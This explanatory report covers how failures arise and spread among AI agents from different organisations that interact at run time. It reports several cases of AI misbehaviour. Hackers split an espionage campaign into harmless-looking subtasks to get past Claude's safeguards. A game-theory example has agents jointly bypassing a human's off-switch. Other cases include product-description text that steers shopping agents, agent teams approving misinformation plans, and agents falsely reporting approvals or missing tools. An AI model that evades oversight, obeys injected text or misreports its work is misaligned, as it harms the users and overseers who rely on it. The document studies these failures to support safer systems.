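# How failures arise and spread among AI agents that meet at run time

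## What is an ad hoc ensemble of AI agents, and what counts as its failure?

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by repeatedly planning a step, acting through a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, and observing the result. Today it usually consists of a large language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text and code) and ordinary software that runs the model and carries out the actions it selects. Many firms and their customers and suppliers now use agents, so one firm's agent increasingly acts on the output of another's. Even if each firm has tested its own agent carefully, it may know very little about how the agents behave as a group.

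In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) do not count software as an agent if it lacks the cycle, even if it contains a language model. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared their framework for the Australian government. The framework divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model, while the scaffold provides access to memory, particular tools and other services. When they say an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, without implying human-like understanding.

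Two agents form a multi-agent system once one can affect the other's actions or information. The link may be a structured request, a message in ordinary English, or a file that both can edit. Two agents that write to the same calendar are therefore linked, even if they never exchange a message.

### Agents that meet at run time

An ad hoc ensemble is a group of agents that start interacting at run time, while they are already at work, although nobody designed or tested them as a group. For example, a buyer's agent orders 1,200 units from a supplier's agent, a carrier's agent books the freight, and a bank's agent pays. Each agent belongs to a different firm.

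Suppose instead that one team had built all four agents as a pipeline. The team would have chosen the order of the steps and the form of every message. It could have tested the whole pipeline on trial purchases, found that the freight step misread the supplier's dates, and fixed whichever side was easier to fix. It could also have kept every part at a known version until the next round of tests. In the ad hoc case, each firm can do these things only for its own agent. The number of agents has little to do with the distinction, since a hundred copies of one design can still be a pipeline if one team controls them all. The ensemble is ad hoc even if all four firms are honest and competent.

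To the buyer's firm, the supplier's agent runs on an unknown platform, meaning a model, software or host about which the other members of the ensemble have no reliable information. The supplier may have replaced the model last night, and the buyer's agent would find the same address and the same kind of reply. Renting a model is different, because a firm whose agent runs on an AI company's model does not face a second agent. Reid and colleagues count the firm and its vendor as joint deployers of a single agent, though the rented model may still be unknown to everyone else in the ensemble.

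Agents can find one another in several ways. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, gives an agent a standard way to discover and call outside tools and data sources. Agent2Agent, which Google published in 2025, does a similar job between agents. An agent's owner posts an "agent card", a short machine-readable file that lists what the agent can do, the address where it takes requests and how callers must identify themselves. Another agent reads the card and sends a task to that address. Both protocols standardize the form of an exchange but do not ensure that its content is right, so a well-formed message can still carry a wrong price. Agents also meet without these protocols, as when a customer's agent fills in a web form that a shop wrote for people.

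Reid and colleagues consulted firms in fields such as online marketplaces, insurance and financial services, and found that in mid-2026 organisations had plenty of agents but seldom connected them on purpose. Coding tools that start several worker agents for parts of one job were an exception. Some customer-facing systems did pass work from a routing agent to a specialist, but often only one agent was active at a time and it received the whole original request, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Agents also met without firms planning it, because consumers' own agents, including those that run on the open-source framework OpenClaw, had begun to use services that firms operate for their customers. How often such unplanned meetings occur is unknown, because consultations with a selection of firms cannot yield a rate.

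### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. A fault is a defect, such as a mistaken line of code or a gap in an instruction. An error is the incorrect internal state that results when the system runs into the fault. A failure occurs when the error reaches the system's boundary and somebody who relies on the system receives the wrong service. A fault does not always cause a failure. It can lie dormant for years because no input triggers it, and an error stays inside the system if a later step corrects it.

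The terms fault, error and failure can be applied to an invented case from Reid and colleagues. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney without giving a departure airport. The chatbot passes the request on accurately, in plain text, to a second agent that makes bookings. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually correct at this company. That assumption is the fault, and it did no damage while the travellers were executives. The error is the trip the booking agent now holds in its working state, in business class and from the wrong city, and the failure is the ticket for that trip. One could also place the fault in the chatbot, which might have asked for an airport before passing the request on. Both readings are consistent with the three terms.

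A handoff occurs when one agent passes a message, result or task to another, and the chain can start again there. The sender's failure becomes a faulty input for the receiver. If the receiver accepts that input as valid, its own state becomes wrong, and its output may mislead a third agent. A cascade is a sequence in which one agent's failure causes errors in other agents, and those errors cause further failures. In the purchase, a wrong figure in the order could carry over into the freight booking and the payment.

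However, the sender need not have failed. The chatbot's message was accurate, but the receiver's designers had not foreseen, specified or tested such an input from another agent. Whether a message is faulty therefore depends partly on which agent receives it, and a sender cannot check its message against the receiver's assumptions if it has no information about them.

Failure is also hard to define for the ensemble as a whole. A failure is a departure from correct service, so someone has to describe what correct service is. The owner of a single agent can do this, and so can the team behind a pipeline, but nobody has done it for the four agents in the purchase. This makes it harder to build an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

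A workable standard is that an ensemble fails when it does not deliver what the agents' owners, and the people who depend on them, could reasonably expect. In a purchase, they could expect the goods to arrive in the quantity ordered and the payment to go once, in the right amount, to the right account. By this standard, an ensemble can fail even if every agent followed its own specification. If the supplier's agent bargains hard and gets a high price, the buyer is worse off, but the ensemble has not failed. It is less clear whether it has failed if the buyer's agent misread an offer and the supplier's agent took advantage of the mistake to get that price. A court might have to look at what each side was entitled to assume.

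Reid and colleagues reserve the term "risk factor" for conditions, such as handoffs in free-form text, that make failure more likely. A system can have several risk factors and still work well, so a dangerous arrangement is not in itself a failure.

### Three tiers of governance

What an owner can do about a failure depends heavily on the rules that bind the other owners. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the minimum common governance between any two interacting agents. For a single deployer, their account comes to roughly this:

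| Tier | Who governs | What the deployer can see | What the deployer can change | Basis of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | All the agents and the medium they share, though the history of a task may lie scattered among them | Any agent's objectives and permissions, and the shared medium | Provenance: the organisation put each agent there |
| Federated | Several organisations accept one framework, which they negotiate or a mediating party sets | Its own agents and what the shared infrastructure discloses; other members' agents may be opaque | Its own agents; the common rules only through the framework | The framework mediates it |
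| Open | No central body; at most, voluntary standards | Its own agents and the messages they exchange with strangers | Its own agents, and the terms on which they deal with a stranger | Verification, or none |

Each tier adds risks to those of the one before. A firm that moves from the first tier to the second still faces the risk of cascading errors among agents, and adds the risk that other members have different goals. In open environments, it also faces counterparties whose claims it may be unable to verify and the collective behaviour of large populations of agents.

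The least governed relation determines a system's tier, so one ungoverned relation puts the whole system in the open tier. The buyer in the example may have a detailed contract with its bank, but if its agent found the supplier on the public web, with no shared rules, that contract does not help with the supplier link. If all four firms traded through a marketplace whose terms bound them all, the same purchase would fall under federated governance, with no change to any of the agents.

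An owner can also be wrong about which tier its system is in. Reid and colleagues warn that firms may place a system in the singular tier because they built it for human customers or suppliers, when somebody on the other side has started to use an agent. From then on the system includes an agent that the firm does not govern. This seems slightly at odds with another of their statements, that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. The supplier in such a case chose only to keep its order page open. It seems better to say that the deployer's choices determine which tiers it is exposed to, and that other people's choices can then determine which of those tiers it is in.

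### Earlier statements of the problem

Computer scientists studied cooperation among unfamiliar agents well before language models could make purchases. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged their field to create an agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". Their examples included rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different parts of the world, and programs that must coordinate with older programs nobody can change any more. Until then, a single group had typically developed a whole team and tuned its members to one another. Robot soccer teams, for example, could rely on "locker room agreements" that their programmers had set before the match.

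The challenge came with a way to score candidates. Let A be a pool of possible teammates, D a domain of tasks, and s(B, d) the score of a team B on a task d. An agent in the pool is competent if it belongs to some team B from the pool whose expected score E[s(B, d)] reaches a minimum s_min on the tasks in D. To compare two newcomers, the tester draws a task and a team of at least two agents that reaches the minimum, removes one member at random, and puts each newcomer in turn in the empty place. After many draws, the newcomer with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. Competence requires only that one such team exist, so a competent agent can still do badly in the team it happens to join.

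Stone and Kraus had already analysed a small version of the problem, in which two agents take turns at three levers with uncertain payoffs. The "teacher" knows the average payoff of every lever. The "learner" cannot use the best lever and always chooses whichever of the other two has given better payoffs so far. The teacher must choose between the best lever and a worse one whose result would inform the learner. The designer controls only the teacher, because somebody else wrote the learner. A firm that sends its agent into an ad hoc ensemble is in much the same position, since it can change its own agent but not the others.

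The 2010 problem is easier than the purchase in two respects. Stone and colleagues assumed that all the teammates want the same outcome, whereas the buyer and supplier disagree about the price. Stone and colleagues also assumed that the newcomer knows the domain and the pool of possible teammates, though it may know only the limits on what a teammate might be like.

In the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* says that confidence in an AI system requires assurance about its behaviour "when interacting with humans and other systems". The commission believed that the methods used for older systems could not supply that assurance and that "an entirely new type" of testing would be necessary. Another chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, lists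 "untested complexities of interaction" between such weapons among the possible causes of unintended escalation. This is perhaps the most extreme case, because rival states develop their weapons separately and could hardly test them together.

Horvitz, Young and colleagues make the engineering argument in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a version of which is an appendix to the commission's report. They describe pipelines, some of them ad hoc, in which one AI system's output is another's input. For example, a system that tracks and classifies objects might feed one that ranks targets, which might feed one that assigns weapons. An unexpected failure in such a chain may come from interactions between the systems, with no single component at fault. Even improving one model can make the whole pipeline perform worse. They say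 that violations of unchallenged assumptions often cause these failures. They cite industry's experience for the general problem but give no count.

Horvitz and colleagues recommend stress-testing the interfaces, which requires testers to know what will connect to what. They concede that work at development time cannot be adequate for combinations the developers did not anticipate, such as a hasty link to an ally's system. Part of the confidence in such combinations must then come from monitoring the combined system and its components while they run.

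## Why can every agent pass its tests and the ensemble still fail?

Safety does not generally compose, meaning that a system made of safe parts may still be unsafe. Rushby (2016), in *Trustworthy Self-Integrating Systems*, illustrates this with two machines used together in some throat operations: a surgical laser and an anaesthesia machine, which usually supplies air enriched with oxygen. The laser is safe in ordinary air, and the anaesthesia machine is safe when nothing nearby can start a fire. When they are used together, the laser can cause burns or even a fire because oxygen is abundant. In today's operating theatres, the anaesthetist prevents this by not adding extra oxygen during such operations.

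Rushby then supposes that the two machines recognise each other and connect without an engineer's help. The laser could request less oxygen, but a faulty device on the same network could send the same request when the patient needs more. The anaesthesia machine might also accept the request and fail to carry it out, so the laser needs an interlock that stops it from firing until the oxygen level has fallen. If the patient suddenly needs enriched oxygen, the combined system has to shut off the laser or alert the staff. A manufacturer that tests only its own machine has no reason to test for any of this. Rushby accepts that a skilled team could build a safe combined system, but an ad hoc ensemble has no such team.

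Anderson (2026) points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group can lack a safety property that every member has, and can also have a dangerous capability that no member has. His example of such a capability comes from a hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which they gave to other Claude agents. This got the campaign past safeguards because it was recognisable only when the subtasks were viewed together.

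### What a test result covers

Suppose a developer tests agent i on inputs drawn from a distribution D_i, and the agent fails on a fraction e_i of them. In the ensemble, the agent's inputs are the outputs of other agents, which follow a different distribution Q_i. The people who rely on the ensemble need to know the failure rate under Q_i, which the developer has not measured.

Let m be the share of inputs in the ensemble that fall outside the tested range, and assume for the moment that the rest arrive in the same proportions as in the test. The failure rate in the ensemble is then

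(1 − m) · e_i + m · r,

where r is the failure rate on the untested inputs. The test says nothing about r, so it could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent failed once in 1,000 tests and a tenth of its new inputs are of an untested kind, the true rate lies between 0.09% and about 10.1%. If all of them are untested, m equals 1 and the test gives no bound at all.

The proportions of different inputs can also change, even when every kind of input was tested. Suppose an agent fails whenever an order mixes two currencies, and one test order in 1,000 does so. Its measured failure rate is 0.1%. If a supplier's agent then quotes every order in two currencies, the rate rises to 100%. In general, the failure rate under Q_i can exceed e_i by at most the total variation distance between D_i and Q_i, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any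 one set of inputs. That distance is 1 if the distributions have no inputs in common.

A developer who knew Q_i could test on it, but Q_i depends on who else is in the ensemble, and it changes when the supplier replaces its model, even if agent i stays the same. It also depends on agent i, because the other agents respond to what it sends them. An upgrade to agent i can therefore change the inputs it receives, which is one way a better model could make a pipeline worse, as Horvitz and colleagues warned.

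Models with similar test scores can behave differently, according to experiments cited by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. In some, several predictors did about equally well on validation data, the examples that developers hold back to check a trained model, but behaved differently under stress tests that imitated deployment. In others, agents could still navigate after their environment changed, but pursued something that had merely accompanied the reward during training. These experiments concerned single models, so they support the mechanism but don't show how often it causes failures in ensembles.

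Testing each machine on more inputs would not have revealed the laser hazard. Each machine can behave correctly on every input and the patient can still be burned, because the danger depends on the state of both machines at once. Someone has to test the two machines together, or at least reason about them together.

### How many groups would need a test?

Testing every group soon becomes impractical. Suppose 50 types of agent are in use and an ensemble contains four different ones. The number of possible groups is

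50 × 49 × 48 × 47 / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 230,300.

If each type exists in three versions, each group of four has 3^4 = 81 variants, for a total of 18,654,300 groups. Testing them one after another, at one minute each, would take about 35 years.

A thousand machines working in parallel could cut the 35 years of testing to 13 days, but only by running each group once. One run is little evidence about agents whose behaviour varies from run to run. To be 95% confident that a group fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. For that many runs of every group, the thousand machines would need more than ten years, and the owners would have replaced most of the agents long before then. Sampling methods can greatly reduce the number of groups to test, but a tester still needs access to the agents, and in an open environment some of them belong to strangers.

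### The telephone precedent

Telephone engineers had this problem with much simpler software. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature as an "increment of functionality" and writes a system as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, where B is the base system, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for some way of combining them. Such features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches.

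The failure comes from combining agents that each work correctly alone. *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* (Turner and Magill, 2013) describes a telephone subscriber who has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. If a second call arrives while she is on the phone, one feature would send it to another number and the other would keep it waiting for her. Separate teams may have designed and tested the two features, and both work as specified, but the switch cannot do both things with one call. A telephone company could deal with this by giving one feature priority or by turning one off while the other was active. The customer lost some of the service she had paid for, but the network kept working.

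That solution needs someone with authority over both features. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003), in *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem*, considered a competitive market in which different companies build the features and "cannot or will not exchange information". Firms whose agents meet in an ad hoc ensemble are in nearly the same position. Since the companies could not compare designs beforehand, Calder and colleagues responded with a technique that works online.

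*Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony* (Lennox and Schulzrinne, 2000) describes further cases that Internet telephony added. In one, a call rings in two places at once, and one of them forwards it to voicemail. Voicemail answers first, which cancels the other branch, so the caller never reaches a person. The paper also lists interactions in which the parties want different things, as when somebody blocks a telemarketer who keeps calling from new identities. Giving one feature priority does not help much there, because the two sides would disagree about which one should have it.

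The precedent is better evidence that such conflicts occur than of how often they do. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, a position paper, argues that after years of work on detecting and resolving interactions, researchers still knew too little about which kinds arise in real systems. Agents are probably harder to manage than telephone features in at least one respect, because a language model will react to any sentence, whereas a feature reacts to a short list of signals.

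### Agents that defer alone and act together

A group can also lose a safety property because its members respond to one another's incentives. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. They start from a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, in which an agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The action is worth u to both the human and the agent, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u, but the agent has only a belief about it.

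If the agent waits, the human approves with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means a more erratic human. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative. When its belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this condition is equivalent to |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). An unsure agent benefits from the human's knowledge, but a sufficiently confident one expects the human's mistakes to outweigh that benefit.

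Agrawal and colleagues call one of two agents individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when the other is switched off. They call the group corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, both agents waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing only its own choice. Second, in every equilibrium without random choices, each agent must find waiting at least as good as its other options.

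Whether individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group depends on what their actions are worth together. Suppose two agents' actions are together worth u1 + u2. Whatever the second agent does then adds the same amount to all three of the first agent's options, so it doesn't affect how the first agent ranks them. This holds even if both agents wait, because under the formula for the human's choices, a decision about two actions splits into two separate decisions. The group is therefore corrigible if each agent is, and the same argument applies to any number of agents.

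Otherwise, the first agent's decision depends on the difference it makes when the second one acts, z = f(u1, u2) − u2, where f gives the joint value. The first agent waits only if its belief about z passes the single-agent test. If σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit on the mean is 0.5, so an agent with μ = 0.4 waits when it is alone. If acting together adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, the mean of z is 0.55 and the agent no longer waits.

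In their worked example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager, who can stop either. If both campaigns run, the budget splits 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4u1 + 0.6u2. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, again with σ = 1 and β = 1. The table lists the first agent's expected payoff, then the second's.

| First agent's choice | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps its campaign |
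|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Scrap the campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When tested alone, the first agent waits, because waiting gives it 0.49 and launching gives it 0.48. When the second agent is present, the first does better by launching, whether the second launches or waits. If the first waited, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Once the first launches, the second does better by launching too. Both therefore bypass the manager, and this is the only equilibrium without random choices.

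Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because the guarantee for all individually corrigible agents disappears once the joint value differs from the sum. The term seems right for the guarantee but may be too bleak for particular groups. The agents in the example were almost indifferent to begin with. The paper's formula implies that with expected values of ±0.2 or closer to zero, the first agent would have waited even if the second launched. The model also has only two agents, which choose at the same time, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs. It is an open question how closely agents built on language models resemble players who calculate expected payoffs.

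A single manager oversees both campaigns, whereas members of an ad hoc ensemble usually answer to different people. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example closer to that case, in which two nations each run a cyber-defence agent. Each agent gets 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. An agent that waits while the other acts gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so an agent that expects the other to act does better by acting too. Agrawal and colleagues chose these payoffs as an illustration, so the example is not evidence of how likely such a crisis is.

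### Teams of agents compared with one agent

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from actual language models in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Several of them work at Anthropic, and they mainly used its Claude models. They gave the same task to one agent and to a team of agents running the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal on a theme that had led to enforcement by a US federal agency, such as raising a regional bank's profits. The other two were to write software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

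Each result was scored on the business goal and on ethics. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well they followed the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude. For the software, it measured how many false articles the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business than the single agent but lower on ethics, on average. In the consultancy tasks, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

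Part of this lead came from refusals, which received a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the lead was still 2.27 points. Because a language model had done the grading, Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave the teams 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The model's scores for the same proposals also favored the single agents, but by a larger margin (0.42 against 0.85).

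Shen and colleagues identified two causes. First, a manager agent divided the task, and agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web, did not consider the ethics of the whole task, whereas single agents always did. Second, agents that noticed a problem often failed to change the outcome. In the consultancy, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had written a more balanced algorithm still approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on a reading of the transcripts, and no experiment tested them by removing one cause at a time.

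The gap also depends on the model. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics deficit in the consultancy tasks shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale, and in the sepsis task it almost disappeared. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because the new model improved the single agents and the teams equally. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two OpenAI models they tried, although one could barely follow the instructions for sending emails. They claim only that, in some realistic cases, good behaviour by one agent does not carry over to a team.

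Unlike ad hoc teams, each of these was designed by one group of researchers who could have tested it as a whole, so the failure to compose appeared under fairly favourable conditions. Developers seldom look for such failures, though. According to Anderson, the system cards that AI companies publish with new models contain almost no multi-agent evaluations. He found only some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

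### When properties do compose

Engineers nevertheless build dependable systems from parts that different companies supply, in large part by using contracts. A contract for component i consists of an assumption A_i about its inputs and a guarantee G_i about its outputs. If A_i holds, so does G_i. To connect two components in a chain, an engineer shows that G_1 implies A_2. Then, if the first component's inputs satisfy A_1, G_1 holds, so A_2 and therefore G_2 hold, and nobody has to test the pair. If all 50 types of agent met one shared contract, 50 verifications could replace the tests of 230,300 groups, at least for the properties in the contract.

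The reasoning also works with probabilities. Suppose each of four agents in a chain breaks its guarantee at most 1% of the time on inputs that satisfy its assumption. The chain then meets its final guarantee at least 96% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. But the 1% limit has to hold for every mixture of permitted inputs. A 1% average failure rate on the developer's own test set is not enough, for the same reason as with the two currencies.

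Both sides must also mean the same thing by their terms. Suppose the buyer's agent guarantees a whole number below 10,000 and the supplier's agent assumes the same. The number 1,200 then passes even if one agent means single items and the other means cartons. In Rushby's medical example, a blood-pressure sensor on a drip stand needs a correction for the patient's height relative to the sensor, so the devices must distinguish corrected from uncorrected readings. They must also agree on which patient they are measuring.

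Contracts that depend on each other need extra care. Suppose the supplier's agent guarantees to ship if the buyer pays, and the buyer's agent guarantees to pay if the supplier ships. Both agents keep their contracts even if they wait forever, so the contracts don't ensure that the goods will arrive. For properties of the form "nothing bad ever happens", engineers can avoid circular reasoning by showing that the property holds at the start, and that each component keeps it at the next step provided the other has kept it so far.

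Some properties of a group can be assured largely by checking each agent separately. Four agents that each have a hard spending limit of $1,000 cannot spend more than $4,000 together, whatever they say to one another. If no agent can send a card number to an outsider, the group cannot do so either. Rushby, following a survey by Trapp and Schneider, describes the simplest class of systems as those that are safe as long as every component meets its own local safety objective. In *Challenges in Composing and Decomposing Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Schmerl, Andersson and colleagues likewise say that assurances are fairly straightforward to compose when they are independent and can be added together. The additive case in the off-switch game is similar.

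Assurances about separate goals can easily fail to be independent. Schmerl and colleagues give the example of a news website that must answer every request within two seconds and keep its costs below a limit. One could argue that the site meets the time limit by adding servers, and that it meets the cost limit by running few of them. Each argument may be sound, but they cannot both hold for the same site under heavy load. Schmerl and colleagues compare assurances for single components to unit tests, which programmers run on one piece of code without testing the whole system. They list finding sufficient criteria for independence as an open problem.

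A contract also covers only what somebody thought to write down. The laser would be safe if its contract assumed low oxygen nearby and the anaesthesia machine guaranteed it, but the laser's designer first has to know that oxygen matters. This illustrates Li and colleagues' point that the guarantees of formal verification are relative to a specification and a model of the environment. Somebody still needs evidence that both match the place where the system will run.

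Agents' messages are much harder to check when they are free text. While the agents run, software can check that a price is a number in the right currency and below a limit, but it has no comparable way to check that a paragraph is honest or that it asks only for things the receiver's designers anticipated. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness (2026)* describes an experiment in which agents had to schedule a meeting for the people they represented. The experimenters replaced one honest agent with one that answered promptly but kept making excuses. The meeting often slipped beyond the requested week because the task did not say how many participants were enough or who could postpone.

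Designers of ordinary distributed systems can verify a specification against a fixed list of faults, such as a computer that stops responding or sends contradictory messages. The stalling agent did not need to do either. A rule about quorum would have stopped this excuse, but a language model can produce others that the rule does not cover.

Firms can recover part of the benefit if they let only structured fields trigger an action. In the purchase, the bank's agent could ignore any accompanying message and pay only when the order number, amount and account match a stored order. This would prevent a persuasive message from triggering a payment. The buyer's and supplier's agents would still have to agree in ordinary English on what happens if the goods arrive late.

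## How does one agent's output become another agent's error?

Suppose the buyer in the running example wants 1,200 bottles of cleaning fluid. The supplier sells it only in cases of 24, and its agent reads the order as 1,200 cases. The supplier ships 28,800 bottles and the buyer pays for all of them, although every message was well formed and none contained a false statement.

### One handoff, step by step

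The buyer's agent has far more information when it writes the order than it will send. The firm's stock records show that it uses about 100 bottles a day and has shelf space for two weeks' supply. The records list every quantity in single bottles, so nothing in them suggests that a quantity needs a unit.

The agent then writes a message with the product code, the delivery address and "quantity: 1200". It leaves out the daily use and the shelf space, either of which would have shown that 28,800 bottles made no sense. It also leaves out the unit. The supplier's order format has no field for the unit, so leaving it out doesn't create a blank.

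The supplier's agent reads the message alongside its own instructions and a catalogue that lists the product as "case of 24, $48". The message arrives intact, but the supplier's agent reads it in a different context from the one the sender wrote it in.

A quantity needs a unit, and the catalogue lists only cases, so the supplier's agent assumes that the buyer wants 1,200 cases. If its customers so far were wholesalers who order by the case, that assumption has always been right.

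On this assumption, the supplier's agent reserves 1,200 cases and sends a confirmation for "quantity: 1200" at a total of $57,600. The buyer's agent finds that the quantity matches its order. It has no earlier price for the product, so it stores $57,600 as the amount due. The bank's agent checks the payment against the stored order and finds no mismatch, because the stored amount came from the supplier's confirmation. With a record of the usual price, about $2 a bottle, the buyer's agent would have calculated a bill of $2,400 and might have stopped.

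The missing unit is the fault, the supplier's internal record of 1,200 cases is the error, and the delivery is the failure. The record may go on to mislead the carrier's agent, but the supplier's agent, as the first receiver, has already made the mistake. The confirmation was the best chance to catch it, but it only repeated the number. A reply of "1,200 cases, 28,800 bottles" would have shown what the supplier's agent had assumed.

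### Five ways a message can mislead

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which the agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had private documents and tools and could reach the others only by message. The 488 scenarios included legal work, contract negotiations and security incidents, and the models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The researchers sorted the failures into 20 modes. Because much of the tagging was automated and people checked what they could, the researchers claim to show which failures occur but do not estimate how often.

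The receiver often replaces missing information with a guess, as the booking agent did when it assumed the traveller was an executive leaving from head office. In the recorded runs, agents sometimes asked a peer to analyse a document that only the asker had. Some peers replied that they did not have it, but others based the analysis on assumptions in their own briefs and did not mention that the document was missing. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which single agents and teams similarly substituted something for a missing item and did not admit that they were unsure. Such a guess does extra harm because it turns an incomplete request into an answer that looks complete.

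Two agents can also interpret the same words differently, as with the quantity in the purchase. A date such as 3/4 or a price without a currency could cause the same trouble. Instructions can change meaning when one agent rewrites them for another. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw price ceilings, renewal caps and approval requirements become narrower or broader, or disappear, when agents delegated work. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites two other studies of such losses. In one, summaries written for a handoff kept the facts but dropped the limits on how agents could use them. In the other, the loss of policy facts rose from 0% when a single agent did the work to 85% when one agent divided it among others.

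A message can become false between the time one agent sends it and the time another uses it. The supplier's agent may report 2,000 cases in stock at nine o'clock and sell most of them to somebody else by noon. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents acted on expired approvals. Lead agents also submitted their final work before others had replied, especially in larger teams. In a report on an antitrust case, one lead agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" without ever contacting the agent that had it.

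A language model receives data and instructions as the same kind of text, so it may obey a sentence that the sender meant only as information. If a supplier's web page tells warehouse staff to round orders up to full pallets, a buyer's agent that reads the page may round up its own order. People can exploit this. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which wording in product descriptions led shopping agents to fill carts with things their users did not intend to buy. The purchases still carried valid digital signatures, which can prove who approved a cart but not whether the customer wanted its contents.

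Receivers also misjudge a sender's authority. If the supplier's agent writes that the buyer's finance department has agreed to a larger order, the buyer's agent may treat that message as the approval itself. In one negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no approval record where it should have been. Receivers can also give a sender too little authority. A security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway because nothing in the protocol made the warning binding.

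A receiving agent could catch many of these mistakes by checking. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that some agents repeated a calculation, but found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent relied on a peer's web quotations and filed its report with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages. In another case, an agent whose browser tool was unavailable said it had no web access, although it could have used its command line. False reports of this kind spread through the group and discouraged further attempts.

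Part of the explanation may be that an agent often cannot open the files or pages its peer used. That would not explain the mistake in the purchase, where the buyer's agent could have asked what one unit contains, or why agents in a fixed pipeline make the same mistake. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that settled on a confident probability even though no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

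### How common is each kind of failure?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, counted failures in teams of agents and produced a taxonomy that several later studies have adopted. They collected traces, full records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven popular frameworks for building these teams. Expert annotators studied 150 traces closely, derived the categories from the failures they saw, and refined the definitions until different annotators applied them the same way. The researchers also had a language model apply the definitions, and the published collection has more than 1,600 labelled traces.

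To measure agreement, they used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. They reached 0.88. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, this corresponds to agreement on 94% of the cases. Because the annotators had refined the definitions together, the figure shows that trained people can apply the categories consistently. It does not show that the categories suit other kinds of system.

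The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups, with these shares of the failures found:

| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
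| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

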